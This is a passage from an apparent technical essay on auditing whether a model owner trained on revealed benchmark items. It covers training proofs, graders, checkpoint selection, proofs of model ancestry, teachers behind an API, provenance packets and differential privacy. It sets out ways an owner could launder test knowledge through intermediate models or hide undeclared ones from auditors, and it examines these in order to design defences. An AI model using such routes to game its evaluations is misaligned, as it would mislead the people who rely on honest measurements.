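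A training proof covers the generated text as part of the dataset, but not the generator or the prompts. The owner could also commit to the generator, the prompts and the random seeds, then prove that the generator produces each record from them. At the speed that Xia and colleagues cite for a 13-billion-parameter model, proving a billion tokens would take about 12 years on one GPU, or under a week on a thousand. The auditor could instead regenerate a random sample, which would take less computation, but if only a few records came from a different source, the sample would probably not include them.

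### Reward models and graders

In reinforcement learning, a grader marks the model's attempts at a task, and the marks determine the updates to the model. The grader may be a reward model, trained to predict which answers people would prefer. If the owner trained the reward model on the revealed items, it might favour methods and phrasings that do well on the test, even when all the practice tasks are new.

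A grader can convey more information when its marks are more detailed. A pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit. Tang and colleagues tested a much richer signal, in which the student wrote all of its own training text and the teacher supplied only probabilities for each next token. A preference still transferred from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. They did not test whether knowledge of a benchmark would transfer in the same way.

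A training proof that takes the marks as given doesn't cover the grader. To cover it, the owner would have to commit to the grader's weights, prove that the grader produced every mark, and account for the grader's own training data.

### Choosing a checkpoint by its test score

The owner can also use the items without training any model on them, by testing many checkpoints and submitting the one with the highest score. Suppose 20 equally capable checkpoints agree on 400 of the 500 items, and each checkpoint has an even chance of answering each of the other 100 correctly. Their scores then have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the best of the 20 will on average be about 1.9 points above the mean. With 1,000 such checkpoints, the best would be about 3.2 points above the mean.

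A model can't learn the test from having its checkpoints compared by their test scores. A choice among 20 checkpoints carries about 4 bits of information, while the answers to 500 four-option questions amount to 1,000 bits. The gain in score from picking the best checkpoint also disappears on sealed items, because luck on one set of questions doesn't carry over to another.

A training proof doesn't show how the owner chose among the 20 checkpoints, since all of them came from the declared data. The auditor could ask the owner to commit to the settings and the number of updates before training starts. The owner would also have to register each run in advance, because otherwise it could do 20 complete runs and submit the best one.

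### Practice material written by staff

An employee who reads the audit log may notice that version 1 did badly on problems about weights and jars, and write 2,000 new exercises on that subject. The exercises would be in the committed dataset, and the training proof would be valid. A semantic filter might catch the exercises closest to the items, but the proof can't cover what the employee read.

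Exercises that the owner committed before the audit don't have this problem. For later ones, the owner could keep the audit log away from anyone who writes or selects training data. The auditor would have to check this through access records and interviews, and a determined owner could get around those checks.

### Proving the whole ancestry

For exposure through other models, the remedy is to extend the proof to every model that contributed to version 2. Call a model a parent if it supplied another model's starting weights, training text, scores or marks, or helped to select its data. An auditor could then accept a model as clean if either of these conditions holds:

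- The owner committed to its weights before the audit revealed the items.
- It has a valid training proof, its dataset passes the absence checks, and all of its parents are clean.

The auditor applies the rule to version 2, then to its parents, and so on until every branch ends in a model or dataset that predates the items. (If the items existed before the audit, this again relies on the auditor having kept them secret.) If an exact item influenced version 2 through this chain, some model must have been the first to train on it, and that model's absence check would fail.

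Suppose the owner's chain has three models:

1. Model A is a copy of version 1 that the owner trained further after the audit, on data that includes the 500 items.
2. Model B is a smaller model trained on A's scores for unrelated questions.
3. Version 2 is version 1 with further training on 50 billion tokens, of which B wrote one billion.

If the auditor asks for a proof of version 2 alone, the owner can provide it. The owner can also provide one for B, whose data contains no test text. The auditor can detect the cheating only by asking for a proof of A, because the owner can't prove both that A's training data produced its weights and that the 75,500 windows are absent from that data.

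Knowledge of a test can survive this many steps under favourable conditions. *Data Laundering* used each student as the teacher of the next, for five generations. Between the first and fifth generations, the two-layer BERT's score on GPQA fell from 74.7% to 72.2% with α = 1, and from 70.7% to 54.0% with α = 0.6. Much less would probably reach version 2, because it receives only text from B, whereas each student received the previous one's output scores.

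The absence checks for three datasets would total about 630 MB, which is manageable. The main burden is computing the training proofs. If the owner had trained A from scratch on 10 trillion tokens, the proof would take about 39,000 GPU-years even at the speed of the adapter proofs described earlier. An owner could avoid this by using only teachers it had committed to before the audit, though these would be older and perhaps less capable.

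The owner could also leave model A out of the declared ancestry and falsely label its outputs as human work. The auditor could require proof that a clean model generated every record written after the audit, but people also write new text, and no such proof exists for it. Recent web pages are just as difficult because they may contain outputs from undeclared models.

### A teacher that belongs to another company

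Suppose A belongs to another company and the owner can reach it only through an API. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) notes that developers can distil from proprietary models this way because the student needs only the teacher's text. The owner has A's answers but not its weights or training data, so the chain of proofs stops at B. The owner may not even know whether the company changed A while the owner was collecting answers.

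The other company could restore the chain of proof by publishing a dated commitment to A's weights and signing each answer to show that those weights produced it. Protected hardware could issue these signatures. If the commitment predates the audit, the auditor needs nothing more from that company. If it doesn't, the company would have to prove how A was trained and which models it was derived from, which might involve another company's model.

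The break matters less if A's developer never had access to the items. But the developer could have received them if the owner used A to answer or mark the test, and the owner could omit those requests from the log it shows the auditor. Hidden signals are also less likely to pass from teacher to student when the two models have different starting weights and the student sees only text, but the two companies may have built on the same open-weight model.

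Where proofs are unavailable, the auditor can ask for documents. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, discuss a similar problem in copyright law. They propose that if a court finds that a model's training infringed copyright, later models "principally derived" from it should be presumed tainted. The developer of a later model could rebut this with a "Provenance Packet", which might contain:

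- cryptographic hashes of the lists of all training and fine-tuning data
- licences for data from third parties
- graphs showing which checkpoints each model came from

The hashes correspond to the dataset commitments in a training proof, and the graphs correspond to the list of parents. The packet doesn't prove that the listed data produced the weights. Auditors and courts would have to examine the records, and the developer would only have to show that its account is more likely true than not. Mukherjee and Chang would place this burden of proof on the developer because it controls the evidence. The same reasoning applies to an owner who wants an auditor to reuse revealed items.

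Their threshold would need to change for test items. It treats a model as principally derived from another if it depends materially on that model, for instance because a substantial share of its data came from there. In the example, B generated 2% of version 2's update, which might not count as substantial. An auditor would have to ask about every parent, however small its share. For a teacher behind an API, the packet could include the contract, the dates of use and a signed statement from the provider about when it trained the model.

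### Limiting an item's influence with differential privacy

Instead of proving an item absent, the owner could try to prove that its presence would have made little difference. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the outcome of training. A training method T that includes random steps is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

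P(T(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(T(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Trainers usually achieve differential privacy by capping the size of each record's gradient and adding random noise at every update. Suppose 20% of training runs without a certain item produce a model that answers it correctly. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, at most about 22% of runs with the item would do so.

The limit becomes much weaker if the dataset contains several copies of the item. For k copies, ε becomes kε, and δ grows as well. The inequality also holds with D and D′ exchanged. If we use whichever direction gives the tighter limit, the 22% becomes 54% for ten copies, 89% for twenty and over 99.9% for a hundred. Reworded copies count as separate records, so the owner can't calculate the limit without knowing how many there are, and the semantic filters failed to solve the problem of finding them.

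The guarantee is also weaker for the whole test than for one item. The 22% figure is for a model trained on all 500 items compared with one trained on the other 499, and training on those 499 may already have raised both models' scores. For a comparison with a model that saw none of the items, k is 500 and kε is 50, which allows almost any change in the score.

A contaminated teacher creates the same difficulty, because every record it writes may contain some information about the items. If B writes a million records, adding noise to version 2's training gives no useful limit on how much information the records pass on together. It would be better to add the noise when training A. Anything computed from a differentially private model's outputs is subject to the same limit as the model, so B and version 2 could learn no more about an item through A than A's ε allows, however many records they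 used.

Adding noise would help an honest owner whose teacher model might have seen an item by accident. But the noise makes models less accurate, and the auditor would need proof that the owner added it. The noise should come from a seed that the owner can't choose, because otherwise the owner could use the noise to write the test answers into the weights.
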